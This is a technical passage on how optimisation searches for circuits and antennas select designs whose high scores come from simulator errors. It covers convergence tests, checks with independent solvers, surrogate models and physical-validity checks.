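Trent McConaghy, who had suggested the amplifier problem to Koza's group, worked on making evolved circuits acceptable to chip designers. McConaghy and Gielen use the word "cheat" for a design that measures well but proves useless on inspection, such as a circuit with too many long, narrow transistors. An engineer who notices the problem can forbid extreme proportions and run the search again, but the next run may produce a different one. In the 2013 patent *Trustworthy structural synthesis and expert knowledge extraction*, McConaghy calls these gaps "holes in goals" and argues that plugging them one at a time is tedious and never guarantees a usable circuit.

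McConaghy's alternative was MOJITO, a system that evolves operational amplifiers (general-purpose amplifiers with two inputs) from a library of about 30 blocks that designers already trust. The library includes three versions of the current mirror, a block that copies a current from one part of a circuit to another. The search chooses among such alternatives and sets component sizes, but it cannot connect components arbitrarily. The blocks allow 3,528 topologies, or arrangements of components, compared with 24 and 64 in two earlier systems limited to trusted structures. In *Trustworthy Genetic Programming-Based Synthesis of Analog Circuit Topologies* (2011), McConaghy, Palmers and colleagues extended the search to more than 100,000 topologies and found it orders of magnitude faster than unrestricted methods.

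MOJITO also restricts how each transistor operates. Its circuits use MOS transistors, in which the voltage on a gate controls the current between a drain and a source. In the simplest model, an n-type MOS transistor is in its usual amplifying region only when

V_GS > V_th and V_DS ≥ V_GS − V_th

where V_GS is the gate-to-source voltage, V_DS is the drain-to-source voltage and V_th is the threshold at which the transistor turns on. With a threshold of 0.45 V and a gate voltage of 0.7 V, the drain needs at least 0.25 V. A circuit that gives it 0.1 V may still score well in SPICE, but the transistor isn't doing the job that the block's designer intended.

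Most programs choose the dimensions of each transistor and rely on SPICE to find the voltages. MOJITO chooses transistor lengths, currents and voltages, then looks up the required width in a table of 350,000 operating points simulated in advance. It can therefore check many operating constraints by simple arithmetic. A new random circuit has to pass three stages:

1. The program adjusts the sizes until the chosen voltages and currents satisfy the constraints, which takes about 1,000 to 3,000 attempts but no circuit simulation.
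2. It simulates the circuit and repeats the check with the calculated voltages, typically for 100 to 300 designs.
3. It adjusts the sizes further until the circuit meets minimum performance requirements, which takes another 300 to 1,000 designs.

The whole procedure usually took less than ten minutes on one computer. McConaghy introduced the stages because complicated amplifiers were dying out before the search had found workable sizes for them. The stages also keep transistors in their intended operating regions, but the patent does not report how many false winners they removed.

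One set of experiments tested whether MOJITO would find the structures engineers expect. With a 1.8 V supply, an amplifier whose inputs sit near 1.5 V needs n-type input transistors, and one whose inputs sit near 0.3 V needs p-type. The search returned the correct type in both cases. A larger run had five goals, including gain, speed and power, and took about 12 hours on 30 processor cores. It returned 1,576 designs. For each one, the search found no other design that was better on one goal and at least as good on the rest. The designs used only 15 topologies, and McConaghy says this fits many designers' expectation that a couple of dozen serve most purposes.

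McConaghy and colleagues call the resulting circuits "trustworthy by construction". The description is reasonable for the topology, because every block has a known purpose and a history of use. It doesn't cover the predicted performance, which still comes from SPICE and its component models. An amplifier built from these blocks can perform worse than predicted because the simulation omitted stray capacitance.

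### Valid circuits that the limits exclude

Each of these restrictions can also reject circuits that would work. Current limits reject the fewest, but they can be too strict for short pulses. ON Semiconductor's published ratings are for steady operation, and the company asks customers to consult it about pulsed use. A rule that applied the 200 mA continuous limit at every instant would reject a circuit with a short 250 mA pulse, although Philips allows peaks of 300 mA.

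Constraints on operating regions exclude more designs. Designers of very low-power circuits sometimes run MOS transistors below the threshold voltage on purpose, which the first condition above would forbid. The argument for these constraints is that unusual operation is often fragile. *GPIC*, a draft paper from MIT by Terry, Marcus and colleagues, argues that circuits using components outside their intended range will probably not behave consistently at different temperatures or on different chips. The paper gives no measurements to support this judgement, and it discusses circuits evolved on real chips, which are scored by measurement rather than by SPICE simulation.

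Restricting the search to trusted blocks excludes more designs than the other limits do. McConaghy acknowledges that the basic version of MOJITO cannot create new structures or handle functions that designers have not already worked on. Unrestricted genetic programming can do both, and has billions of possible topologies to search.

How much this matters depends on how expensive a mistake would be. McConaghy and Gielen say that the masks for making a chip can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and that an unfamiliar topology significantly raises the risk of having to redesign the chip and make new masks. In that setting, it may be worth losing some good designs to avoid bad ones. For a circuit like Forstén's, made from a handful of cheap transistors, it makes more sense to enforce the datasheet ratings, leave the structure unrestricted and build the winning design.

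In *Genetic Programming with Reuse of Known Designs*, McConaghy, Palmers and colleagues (2007) proposed a compromise in which the search starts from trusted blocks but can add new structures, which the program tracks. According to the patent, new structures are rewarded only if they improve performance. Engineers can use the tracking to see which parts of a circuit need closer inspection, but the method does not filter out simulator artefacts, because a structure that exploits a model error also improves the simulated performance.

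## Repeating the simulation with a finer mesh or a fuller model

A design that passes every rule on geometry, current and voltage can still have a false score. Simulating it again with a finer mesh (smaller pieces for the solver to work with) or a shorter time step shows whether the score depends on the mesh or time step. Engineers can also add physics that the first model left out, such as the edges of a real ground plane, and see whether the score changes. Either rerun can take far longer than the original simulation, so engineers often run them only on the best designs from a search.

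### How a convergence test works

A solver calculates fields or currents at a limited number of points, and its error should shrink as the points get closer together. To check whether a design's score depends on the mesh, the engineer solves the design again on a finer mesh and compares the quantities in the fitness function. If the gain drops from 14 to 9 dBi when the engineer halves the spacing, much of the original score was an error caused by the coarse mesh. If the gain changes by only 0.02 dB, the mesh probably did not produce the score.

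When the error shrinks in a regular way, three results are enough to estimate the answer on an infinitely fine mesh. NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a tutorial on airflow simulation hosted by NASA, writes the error as

error = C hᵖ

where h is the mesh spacing, C is a constant and p is the order of convergence. If f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the results on a fine, a medium and a coarse mesh, and the spacing grows by the same ratio r each time, then

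p = ln[(f₃ − f₂) / (f₂ − f₁)] / ln r

f₀ ≈ f₁ + (f₁ − f₂) / (rᵖ − 1)

where f₀ is the extrapolated answer.

Suppose an evolved antenna has a simulated gain of 7.40 dBi with a 4 mm mesh, 6.80 dBi with 2 mm and 6.65 dBi with 1 mm. The gain falls by 0.60 dB and then by 0.15 dB, a ratio of 4, so the order of convergence is p = ln 4 / ln 2 = 2. The extrapolated gain is 6.65 + (6.65 − 6.80)/3 = 6.60 dBi. A search that used the 4 mm mesh would have overestimated this antenna's gain by 0.80 dB.

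The observed order of convergence, p, can differ from the method's theoretical order. In the tutorial's example, the pressure in an air inlet, p was 1.79 instead of 2. If the changes don't shrink steadily from mesh to mesh, the extrapolation is meaningless. A small change is also weak evidence of convergence if the engineer barely refined the mesh, and the NPARC Alliance recommends a refinement ratio of at least 1.1.

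For wire antennas, URE describes a simpler version without extrapolation. The engineer adds 50% more segments for each run and stops when the maximum gain and impedance no longer change significantly. This would catch Cebik's antenna with thick arms and thin tails, which passed the average gain test but never converged.

### Wire meshes that are too fine

Thin-wire solvers limit how fine the mesh can be, because their approximation fails when segments are short compared with the wire's radius. Burke (2019) says in the *NEC-5 Validation Manual* that problems with the standard filament formula begin when segments are shorter than about five radii. When segments are much shorter than the radius, the calculated current grows to unrealistically large values.

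The segment length at which the simulation fails depends on the antenna's shape. Burke modelled a thick dipole half a wavelength long, with a radius of a hundredth of a wavelength. The results diverged when the segments were shorter than about 0.16 radii, which corresponds to about 310 segments. A square loop of the same wire, with sides a tenth of a wavelength long, failed when the segments were about one radius long, or ten per side, because short segments overlap at the corners. An evolved antenna with many bends has the same problem.

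NEC-5 uses a more exact formula, and with it the dipole's results stayed smooth up to 5,000 segments. Even then, the impedance may appear not to converge, because shorter segments narrow the gap containing the simulated source, which increases the gap's capacitance. An engineer who didn't know this could reject a sound design.

The range of usable segment counts can be too small for a comparison between meshes. At 8.47 GHz, for example, NEC2's limits without the extended kernel allow only one segment count for a 1 cm wire.

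### Optimised designs that depended on the mesh

One evolutionary search exploited errors in a coarse antenna model. *Evolutionary Algorithm Designed Broadband Plate Antenna for F-5 Vertical Stabilizer* describes an antenna for a fighter jet's tail fin. The program modelled the outline of a metal plate as a loop of wires and used few segments per wire to save time. Some simulations returned a negative resistance without an error message. A passive antenna cannot have negative resistance, because it would have to supply power to the transmitter.

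Negative resistance also makes the calculated VSWR negative. For example, −25 ohms on a 50 ohm cable gives a VSWR of −2. Because the search minimised total VSWR, it ranked these faulty models above a perfect match, which has a VSWR of 1, and they quickly dominated the population. The fix was to give every design with negative resistance the same very poor score as a failed simulation. That rule penalises only impossible values. If a coarse mesh turned a true resistance of 20 ohms into a false 50, the design would pass with an apparently perfect match, and a rerun on a finer mesh might be the only way to expose the error.

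Refinement has exposed such errors in other fields, with other kinds of optimiser. *Topology optimization of conduction-radiation problems based on a ray-tracing approach* (2026) describes an optimised heat sink with irregular bends. The suspected cause was the coarse set of angles used to calculate radiation. Repeating the optimisation with three times as many angles and three times as many points reduced the problem.

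*Recursive Improvement of a Differentiable Scientific Software Ecosystem* (2026) compares two designs for a diffusion problem, one optimised for perfect materials and the other to tolerate material errors. On the grid used for optimisation, the tolerant design's worst result was about 5% better than the ordinary design's, but on a finer grid it was worse. The study could not determine how much of the reversal came from the grid and how much from stopping the optimisation early or testing too few conditions.

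Testing only the winning design on a finer mesh doesn't show whether a search on that mesh might have chosen a different one. *Automated, physics-guided, multi-parameter design optimization for superconducting quantum devices* (2025) measured this by repeating whole optimisations with 3 to 10 rounds of mesh refinement per simulation. The final dimensions were accurate only with eight or more rounds.

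### Tightening a SPICE simulation

For a circuit, the equivalent of a finer mesh is a shorter time step and a tighter error tolerance. SPICE's main tolerance, RELTOL, is normally 0.001. Kundert and Clifford explain in *Achieving Accurate Results with a Circuit Simulator* that this does not make the result accurate to 0.1%, because SPICE compares each estimate with the previous one, not with the true solution. They advise tightening RELTOL first. Limiting the time step alone does not tighten the tolerance to which SPICE solves the voltages at each step.

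An engineer can therefore run the winner at the default setting, repeat the run with RELTOL at 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵, and compare the waveforms and scores. Extrapolation is rarely practical because SPICE changes the step length during a run. For the two common integration methods, trapezoidal and second-order Gear, halving a short step cuts the error made in that step to about an eighth.

These methods calculate how capacitors and inductors behave from one step to the next, and the trapezoidal method can create an oscillation. Take a voltage that should decay with a time constant τ. With a step of length h, the trapezoidal method multiplies it at every step by

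(1 − h/2τ) / (1 + h/2τ)

If τ is 1 ns and h is 100 ns, the factor is −0.96. The real voltage would vanish within one step, but the simulated one changes sign at each step and takes dozens of steps to die away. With a 1 ns step the factor is 0.33, close to the true value of 0.37, and the false ringing disappears. NI's *Numerical Oscillations* lists the usual triggers as sudden changes in an inductor's current, a capacitor's voltage or a switch's conductance.

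Gear integration suppresses this ringing, but it also weakens real oscillations. Analog Devices' *SPICE Differentiation* (2015) demonstrates this with a lossless circuit of a 50 millihenry inductor and a 0.1 microfarad capacitor, which should ring forever at about 2.25 kHz after a brief pulse of current. In PSpice, which uses a modified Gear method, the ringing died away when the maximum step was 50 microseconds, about nine steps per cycle. With fixed steps of that length, the standard second-order Gear method would remove about 22% of the amplitude in every cycle, compared with about 0.06% for 5 microsecond steps.

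The second example is an audio amplifier whose stabilising capacitor is too small. PSpice showed a stable output, while LTspice, Analog Devices' own simulator, showed it oscillating. PSpice came close to LTspice's result when forced to take small enough steps. Analog Devices has an interest in making a rival product look bad, but *Accuracy and Integration Methods*, from another simulator company, SIMetrix, shows the same damping in a lossless circuit.

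Hidden oscillation is the more dangerous error for a search that rewards a steady output, because an unstable amplifier could win. None of these sources reports an evolved circuit that won this way. To check a winner, an engineer can rerun it with the trapezoidal method and a tight tolerance, and add a small disturbance, because a simulation starts from a balanced state without the noise that sets off a real oscillator. Kundert and Clifford recommend time steps of no more than a tenth of the expected period, since longer ones can lose the disturbance.

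A badly chosen rerun can also reject good circuits. *Validation and Simulation Catch Different Errors* (2026), which evaluated circuits generated by language models, first measured a success rate of 94.0%, five percentage points below the corrected figure. The test program had used SPICE to solve for a steady state in every circuit, and six of the nine failures were relaxation oscillators, which never reach one.

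### Why a converged answer can still be wrong

Burke separates numerical modelling error from physical modelling error. Numerical error occurs when the solver fails to satisfy the field conditions for the idealised antenna in the input file. Physical error occurs when that antenna differs from the real one, for instance because the engineer simplified a part or left out a large object nearby. Refining the mesh reduces only numerical error, and Burke writes that engineers must usually judge physical error from experience.

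Burke's comparison with published measurements illustrates the difference. The antenna was a 6 cm vertical wire on a metal box 10 cm on each side. One NEC-5 model had 8 segments on the wire and a 10 by 10 mesh on each face of the box, and the other had twice as many divisions in each direction. The two models' results agreed well, but both were shifted slightly in frequency from the measurements. The real box stood on a ground plane 78 cm square, while the model's plane was infinite. Burke does not say whether this caused the shift, which could also have come from the construction of the antenna or from reading values off a published graph.

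Some numerical errors also remain after refinement. Where a thick wire joins a thin one, NEC-2 converges to the wrong solution because it places the current on the wire's axis. Thin-wire models are also inaccurate for parallel wires whose centres are less than about two diameters apart. The current crowds onto the facing sides, but the models treat it as even all the way round, and adding segments along the wires cannot correct this. When Burke modelled the wires' surfaces with small flat patches, the results followed the expected trend down to a spacing of 1.1 diameters.

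SPICE has a similar built-in error. It adds a tiny conductance, normally 10⁻¹² siemens, across transistor junctions and diodes to help it find a solution. At 10 V this passes 10 picoamps, about three-quarters of the current from the 13.7 picoamp source in Koza's amplifier. Tightening RELTOL doesn't change this conductance, so an engineer has to reduce it separately to see whether the circuit depends on it.

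### Linden's ground plane

Linden's crooked-wire antennas show what a fuller model can reveal. Linden searched for a 1,600 MHz antenna with even gain across the sky more than 10 degrees above the horizon. The best early design had seven wires, and its computed gain over an infinite ground plane varied by about 4 dB across that region. When Linden built it and tested it on a metal sheet 1.2 metres square, the gain varied by about 6 dB. Linden attributed the extra variation to the edge reflections described earlier.

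Linden then simulated the antenna on a finite, perfectly conducting plane. The comparison covers one vertical slice of the pattern, the same slice that varied by about 1 dB in the infinite-plane simulation and 5 dB when measured. The finite-plane simulation had peaks and dips in the same places as the measurement, but they were somewhat larger. This agreement supported Linden's explanation.

The fuller model was too slow for the search because each simulation took more than 24 hours, so a run of 3,750 would have taken over ten years. It was slow because it needed so many segments. Linden's appendix recommends modelling a finite plane as a grid of wires no more than a tenth of a wavelength apart, which means roughly 8,300 segments for this sheet, compared with about 30 for the antenna itself.

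The gap between 4 and 6 dB could mean that the search exploited the missing edges, or only that the model was inaccurate for every antenna. Exploitation is possible in principle because an antenna that radiates strongly along the sheet sends more power to the edges, and the infinite-plane model leaves out their effect. The search could therefore have favoured antennas whose performance drops unusually far on a real sheet.

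The evidence suggests an ordinary modelling error. Linden generally saw unpredicted ripple when tests included a ground plane, and one of the affected antennas was a loaded monopole whose basic form a person had designed. A conventional design can also show a large gap between simulation and measurement. If the wave from the edges has 20% of the direct wave's amplitude, the gain swings by 3.5 dB as the two reinforce and partly cancel. That would spoil any nearly flat pattern, whether a person or a program had designed the antenna.

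If a search exploits an error in the simulator, that error should be larger for the winning designs than for ordinary ones. *HFORD* (2026) describes this pattern in surrogate models for tiny inductive components on chips. A surrogate can be accurate on test designs it was not trained on, yet lead an optimiser to a design that misses the target in a full electromagnetic simulation. Linden could have looked for the same pattern by simulating, say, ten random antennas on the finite sheet, at about a day each, and comparing their ripple with the winner's. The thesis reports no such comparison.

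## Checking the design with an independent solver

Refining the mesh does not remove an error built into a solver's method, such as the filament approximation that fails for close parallel wires. An engineer can look for such an error by running the winning design in a second solver that uses a different method. If the first solver gives a gain of 14 dBi and the second gives 9 dBi, at least one is wrong. If both give 14 dBi, the agreement is more reassuring the more the solvers differ, because similar solvers can have the same error.

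### What makes two solvers independent

Solvers can differ in the equations they solve, how they divide the problem into pieces, how they model the source, and their code.

NEC uses the method of moments, which solves only for the currents on the metal, so it needs no mesh in the air around the antenna. It is less accurate when wires are thick, close together or joined at sharp angles.

A finite element program solves for the field in the space around the antenna. It fills that space with a mesh of small blocks, usually tetrahedra, and approximates the field inside each one with a simple formula. It can treat a wire as a solid cylinder, so it doesn't need the thin-wire approximation. The mesh has to end somewhere, so the program surrounds it with an artificial boundary that should absorb outgoing waves. If the boundary is too close to the antenna or absorbs poorly, some of the wave reflects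 back and distorts the result.

The finite-difference time-domain method (FDTD) also fills the space, usually with box-shaped cells, and calculates how the fields change from one short time step to the next. A slanted wire becomes a staircase unless the program treats it specially. Waves also travel slightly too slowly on the grid. For cubic cells of width Δ and the longest stable time step, a wave moving along one axis of the grid is slow by a fraction of roughly

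(π²/9)(Δ/λ)²

With ten cells per wavelength, the error from the FDTD grid is 1.1%, enough to make a 2 GHz antenna appear to resonate about 20 MHz too low. NEC has no grid in the air, so it doesn't have this error, while FDTD with solid wires doesn't have the error that comes from NEC treating wires as filaments. An artefact of either kind should therefore show up as a disagreement between the two solvers. Some FDTD programs use their own thin-wire approximation to save cells, which makes the comparison much less useful for thick or crowded wires.

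The source model matters most for impedance. NEC2 usually applies a voltage across one segment, while a finite element program can send a wave down a short length of modelled cable. If both solvers use a simple gap source, neither models the real connector.

Separately written programs are unlikely to contain the same bug, but related ones often share approximations. NEC2 and its successor NEC4 both overstated the gain of Cebik's two dipoles at a narrow angle, so an engineer who compared NEC2 only with NEC4 would have underestimated NEC2's error. A comparison with MININEC, which has a different origin, revealed NEC2's error on the folded dipole.

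A second solver won't reveal an error in the description of the antenna if the engineer gives both programs the same description. For example, if both models use an infinite ground plane, both solvers can predict good performance from an antenna that performs badly on a real, finite sheet. Automatically converting the first solver's input file for the second also carries over any mistake in the dimensions, so rebuilding the model from the workshop drawing is safer.

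Good solvers can also disagree about antennas designed by people. Vasylchenko, Schols and colleagues (2009), in *Quality Assessment of Computational Techniques and Software Tools for Planar-Antenna Analysis*, compared six programs on four flat antennas, taking care to use each program as well as possible. The "World GSM Antenna", which is particularly hard to simulate, was used again in a later benchmark. *State-of-the-Art in Antenna Software Benchmarking* (Vandenbosch, 2014) reports that the results were considerably better than in 2009 but still not fully satisfactory. A gap between two solvers therefore does not prove that a search exploited an error. To judge the gap, an engineer needs to know how much the same solvers disagree on ordinary antennas of the same type.

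Simple test problems can provide part of that baseline. Hamburg University of Technology's *Numerical Benchmarks* describes a project that ran two commercial programs and the university's own code on a thin dipole, a circular loop and a metal box with two openings. Agreement on these shapes shows that the programs work and that the user has set them up properly. It is little evidence that the programs will be accurate for a tangle of bent wires, where their approximations are much less reliable.

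### How much of a false gain the second solver reveals

In the earlier example, a search through 10,000 equally good candidates inflated the winner's gain by 3.85 dB when the errors had a standard deviation of 1 dB. Suppose the second solver's errors have the same spread, and the correlation between the two solvers' errors is r. For normally distributed errors, the winner's expected error in the second solver is

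r × 3.85 dB

If the errors are independent, r is 0 and the second solver removes all of the inflation on average. If r is 0.8, the second solver still overstates the gain by 3.1 dB. The engineer sees the score fall by only 0.8 dB and may take that as confirmation, although the true gain is 3.85 dB below the search's score.

The fall also varies from case to case. At r = 0.8, the second solver's error varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 dB. In about one case in ten, the second solver would compute a gain for the winner at least as high as the first did.

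You can think of r as the share of the error variance that comes from causes the solvers have in common. If both solvers omit the edges of the ground plane, and that omission accounts for 80% of each one's error variance, then r is 0.8 even if they share nothing else.

Comparing the solvers on ordinary designs does not reveal r, because the engineer sees only the difference between them. For equal errors with standard deviation σ, the difference has a standard deviation of

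σ√(2(1 − r))

With σ = 1 dB and r = 0.8, the disagreement between the solvers is 0.63 dB. Two more accurate solvers with independent errors of 0.45 dB would disagree by the same amount, but the winner's inflation would be only 1.7 dB, and the second solver would on average reveal all of it. Measuring a few built antennas can distinguish these two cases, but running more simulations with the same pair of solvers can't.

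Trucano, Pilch and Oberkampf, in *On the role of code comparisons in verification and validation*, distinguish between verification, which asks whether a program solves its equations correctly, and validation, which asks whether the results match reality. They call using code comparisons for validation "improper and dangerous". They accept that comparisons may help with verification but think better methods should come first. Comparing two programs' results for an evolved design is still worthwhile, because a large disagreement is a good reason not to build the design yet. Their warning applies when the programs agree and the engineer decides that a measurement is unnecessary.

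### The TDRS-C antenna

One evolved antenna was simulated in a second solver before anyone built it. In *Evolutionary Design of a Phased Array Antenna Element*, Globus, Linden and Lohn describe a design for TDRS-C, a planned NASA communications satellite with an array of 46 small antennas, or elements. Each element needed a gain above 15 dBic straight ahead, above 10 dBic at 20 degrees to the side, and below 5 dBic beyond 30 degrees. (dBic is gain in decibels relative to an isotropic radiator of circularly polarized waves, whose field rotates as they travel.) The specification called for two types of element, one for receiving at 2,200 to 2,300 MHz and another for transmitting and receiving at 2,030 to 2,113.5 MHz, but the team looked for one design that could do both jobs.

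The team restricted the search to a row of wire crosses along a common axis, a form of Yagi antenna. The algorithm chose the total height, the spacing and the size of each cross. To save time, they simulated every candidate in NEC4 over an infinite ground plane, which they found accurate enough.

The search had three stages:

1. About 150 runs of a genetic algorithm, each with different settings, simulated up to 50,000 designs apiece.
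2. The best design from each run became the starting point for a hill climb, which makes random changes and keeps improvements, with up to 100,000 further simulations.
3. The 23 best results went through another hill climb of the same length.

If every run used its full allowance, the search ran nearly 25 million simulations, giving it many chances to find designs that NEC4 overrates. The fitness function included a small safety margin because, as Globus and colleagues put it, simulation is never completely accurate. According to Linden and colleagues, the function rewarded gain up to 15.25 dBic straight ahead and 10.25 dBic at 20 degrees, 0.25 dB above each requirement. In the 10,000-candidate example, that margin would cover the inflation in the winner's score only if the solver's errors had a standard deviation of about 0.065 dB.

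Most of the 23 finalists nearly met the specification, and one exceeded it. The team reanalysed that one in WIPL-D 5.2, a commercial solver they considered more accurate, and adjusted it slightly with another evolutionary algorithm at JEM Engineering, Linden's company. The final antenna had 15 crosses and was 47 cm high. The team built it and measured it in a test chamber, and Globus and colleagues found the results "largely consistent with the simulation".

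Neither paper reports how much NEC4 and WIPL-D disagreed, or whether the design still met the specification in WIPL-D before the adjustment. The adjustment may have fixed a shortfall that NEC4 had missed, or it may have improved a design that already passed. The case therefore shows how a team used the check, but it does not document an artefact found that way. The team ran only one finalist in WIPL-D, so the case also does not show how often the designs that scored best in NEC4 would have failed there.

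WIPL-D was only partly independent of NEC4. Both programs use the method of moments, but different people wrote WIPL-D, and it describes the current with polynomials over longer pieces of wire or plate. The comparison should have revealed errors caused by NEC4's short segments, but it could have missed an error from treating wires as thin, since that could have affected both programs.

### Why retuning weakens the check

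WIPL-D's first result was a fair test because, before the tuning began, its errors could have affected the choice of design only where NEC4 shared them. Once an algorithm tunes the design by keeping the variations that score best in WIPL-D, it also favours variations that WIPL-D overrates, just as the original search did with NEC4.

Suppose, as an invented example, that WIPL-D first gives a gain of 14.6 dBic and tuning raises it to 15.3. Some of the extra 0.7 dB may be error, and running WIPL-D again would not show how much. Choosing the best of 100 equally good variations with independent errors of 0.3 dB would add 0.75 dB of false gain on average. Variations made during minor tuning are similar and share most of their errors, so the false gain for the TDRS-C antenna was probably much smaller.

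Retuning still has some value. A design that passes in both solvers is a false winner only if both err in its favour, which is less likely than an error in one. The engineer can check whether the tuned design still passes in the first solver by running it there again. But both solvers have now helped select the design, so neither gives an unbiased estimate of the gain. A third solver that no search has used, such as an FDTD program, would give a fresh estimate. The TDRS-C team instead tested a prototype in a chamber, which was their only check that had played no part in choosing the design.

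An engineer who expects to adjust the design can tune it in the second solver and reserve a third for a single final run. If the design fails that run and the engineer adjusts it again, the third solver has also become part of the search.

### Evolved logic circuits that failed in SPICE

*Transistor-Level Evolution of Digital Circuits Using a Special Circuit Simulator*, by Žaloudek and Sekanina, gives the clearest figures on rejected designs. They evolved small logic circuits with a fast simulator they had written, then tested the winners in SPICE.

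The simulator gives each point in the circuit one of six labels (strong 1, weak 1, strong 0, weak 0, disconnected or undefined) instead of calculating its voltage. It follows each signal from the power supply and ground through the transistors that are switched on. As in real circuits, an n-type transistor weakens a 1 and a p-type transistor weakens a 0. The program tries every combination of inputs and gives one point for each correct output, or 0.75 if the output is correct but weak.

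The fast simulator was about 209 times faster than SPICE on one test problem. At those speeds, 500,000 generations would take about seven minutes instead of almost a day. Žaloudek and Sekanina also excluded connections that designers know to be poor, such as an n-type transistor connected directly to the positive supply.

Simple gates caused few problems, and the search mostly rediscovered the standard circuits for them. In SPICE, the evolved XOR gates showed no significant loss of signal with input pulses as short as 1.5 nanoseconds and with up to ten other gates connected to the output. More complex circuits often failed despite perfect scores in the fast simulator. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

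| Circuit (maximum transistors) | Runs | Perfect in fast simulator | Also correct in SPICE | Perfect scorers that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchable NAND/NOR gate (10) | 100 | 100 | 33 | 67% |
| Multiplexer (15) | 100 | 100 | 49 | 51% |
| Multiplexer (8) | 100 | 95 | 19 | 80% |
| Full adder (30) | 20 | 17 | 4 | 76% |
| Full adder (25) | 20 | 8 | 1 | 88% |
| Full adder (23) | 20 | 2 | 0 | 100% |
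| Full adder (21) | 20 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

Of the 323 circuits with perfect scores, 217 (67%) failed in SPICE. Among the 67 NAND/NOR gates that failed, 55 gave the wrong output for only one of the eight input combinations.

The SPICE outputs roughly followed the intended pattern but were badly degraded for some inputs. Žaloudek and Sekanina attribute the failures to physical properties of transistors that their fast simulator leaves out. It uses labels such as "strong 1", which don't specify a voltage or resistance, so it cannot calculate how far an output voltage drops.

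The failure rate was higher when the search could use fewer transistors. Among multiplexers, it rose from 51% to 80% when the limit fell from 15 transistors to 8. A tight limit may leave few circuits that work in reality, so a larger share of the perfect scores comes from circuits that depend on what the simulator omits. The adders show the same tendency, but the tightest limits together produced only three perfect scores.

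SPICE could expose these circuits because it is separate code that the search had not used, and because it models transistors in much more detail. Circuits that passed could still depend on something SPICE omits, such as stray capacitance between wires. The check takes little computation because each run ends with one circuit to test. A search program could run SPICE whenever a circuit reaches a perfect score and continue searching if the circuit fails.

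### When the checking solver also trained the surrogate

Žaloudek and Sekanina's fast simulator used its own rules, but many recent searches use a surrogate model trained on a solver's results. Rerunning the winning designs in that solver shows whether the surrogate predicted their performance correctly. It can't reveal the solver's own errors, because they are in the training data and the rerun repeats them.

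*Multi-Label Classification with Constrained Search for Inverse Design* (Rather, Claussen and Ho, 2026) gives detailed results for this kind of check. The antenna is a grid of 16 by 16 copper squares joined by 480 switches, and changing the switches changes its resonant frequency. The researchers simulated 31,659 switch patterns in CST Microwave Studio, a commercial electromagnetic solver, and trained a neural network on 22,152 of them.

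Their first network shows that a surrogate can have a low average error and still be useless for design. It predicted how much signal the antenna reflects at each of 1,001 frequencies with an average error of only 1.2 dB, but it misplaced the resonance by an average of 1.46 GHz in a range only 5 GHz wide. Each resonance is a narrow dip in a nearly flat curve, so a network can achieve a low average error by fitting the flat parts. They replaced it with a network that estimates the probability of a resonance in each of 100 frequency intervals.

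The search used simulated annealing, which changes one switch at a time and sometimes accepts a worse pattern to avoid getting stuck. Like an evolutionary algorithm, it selects designs with the highest predicted scores. For each of 22 target frequencies, it scored 50,000 patterns and produced ten designs. The team limited the patterns to sizes that were well represented in the training data.

They then simulated all 220 designs in CST, using the same procedure as for the training data. Only 166 had a resonance of −8 dB or deeper within 1 GHz of the target, with a median frequency error of 152 MHz. The other 54, about a quarter of the total, were false winners of the surrogate even by this generous standard. Only 132 designs reached −10 dB, the usual standard for a good match.

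When Rather and colleagues took the best of the ten designs for each target, the median error fell to 23 MHz. Most of that improvement can come from having ten attempts. About 29% of all 220 designs were within 100 MHz of their target. If errors are spread evenly over that range and the ten designs are independent, the closest of ten has a median error of about 23 MHz, the same as the published figure. Taking the best of ten is a sensible way to use a surrogate. It was also efficient, because a search that used CST directly had a median error of 35 MHz after 200 simulations per target. But both methods used CST to choose the final design, so the CST result for that design is no longer an independent check.

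Errors in CST's model could matter a great deal because the resonances are narrow, with a median width of 20 MHz in the training data. A 1% error in the calculated frequency would move a 3 GHz resonance by 30 MHz, which is more than that width. The model also treats closed switches as perfect copper and open ones as complete gaps. Real switches have resistance and capacitance that shift the resonance, and a different solver with the same ideal switches would have the same error. The team had not built the antenna, and they say that only a measured prototype can establish the gap between simulation and hardware.

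### Theory, full simulation and validity checks in AbsorbEvo

A fast model based on separate theory is more independent of the solver than a trained surrogate, because it doesn't learn the solver's errors. *AbsorbEvo* (Feng, Zhao and Yao, 2026) used such a model with an AI agent that designs microwave absorbers, materials that reduce radar reflections. The agent designed coated honeycomb panels and lattices with repeating curved surfaces.

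In each round, a language model suggests which dimensions or material properties to change. A program generates 48 candidates, and a theoretical model ranks them by treating each structure as a few uniform layers. Only the top candidate goes to CST's finite element solver. The score is coverage, the fraction of the target frequency band in which the absorber meets its reflection limit. The agent had five rounds for each of 24 test tasks, and in 19 of them it found a design that met the target in CST.

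Feng and colleagues compared the theory with CST on 474 honeycomb cases and 474 lattice cases. The rank correlation between the two was 0.978 for honeycombs and 0.935 for lattices, where 1 means identical order. The mean error in coverage was 0.033 for honeycombs and 0.064 for lattices, but a tenth of the lattice cases had errors of at least about 0.14. A lattice with a predicted coverage of 0.95 could therefore have a coverage of 0.81 in CST.

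These cases came from a mixture of earlier simulations, so they don't show how accurate the theory is for the candidates it ranks first, where selection should favour overestimates. In one worked example, the theory predicted only 0.91 for a honeycomb that reached 0.954 in CST, above its target of 0.95. Rejecting every design with a prediction below the target would have discarded this honeycomb.

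The agent's software also checks whether each CST result is physically possible. An absorber cannot reflect more power than it receives, so the program rejects any result with more than 100.5% reflected. The program also checks reciprocity, which in these materials means that conversion between the two polarizations of the wave should be equal in both directions. In one test the solver converged, but the program rejected the result because the two values differed by more than the tolerance of 0.0001. Feng and colleagues do not report what caused the difference or how much it affected the calculated absorption.

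They also inserted 20 deliberate faults, including errors in the power calculation. The checks detected all 20 and raised no false alarms on 17 sound results. Even if the faults were a random sample of those that occur in practice, this result would be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 14%. The team chose the faults in advance, so the checks may do worse on errors nobody thought of.

The program's power check cannot detect an error in the reflection that CST calculates. It tests whether reflected, transmitted and absorbed power add up to 100%, but no power passes through the metal backing, and the program calculates absorption by subtracting reflection from 100%. If CST gives 2% reflection where the true value is 20%, the program calculates 98% absorption and the total is still 100%. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the check tests only the processing of the results. The average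 gain test for wire antennas is more informative because NEC calculates the supplied and radiated power separately.

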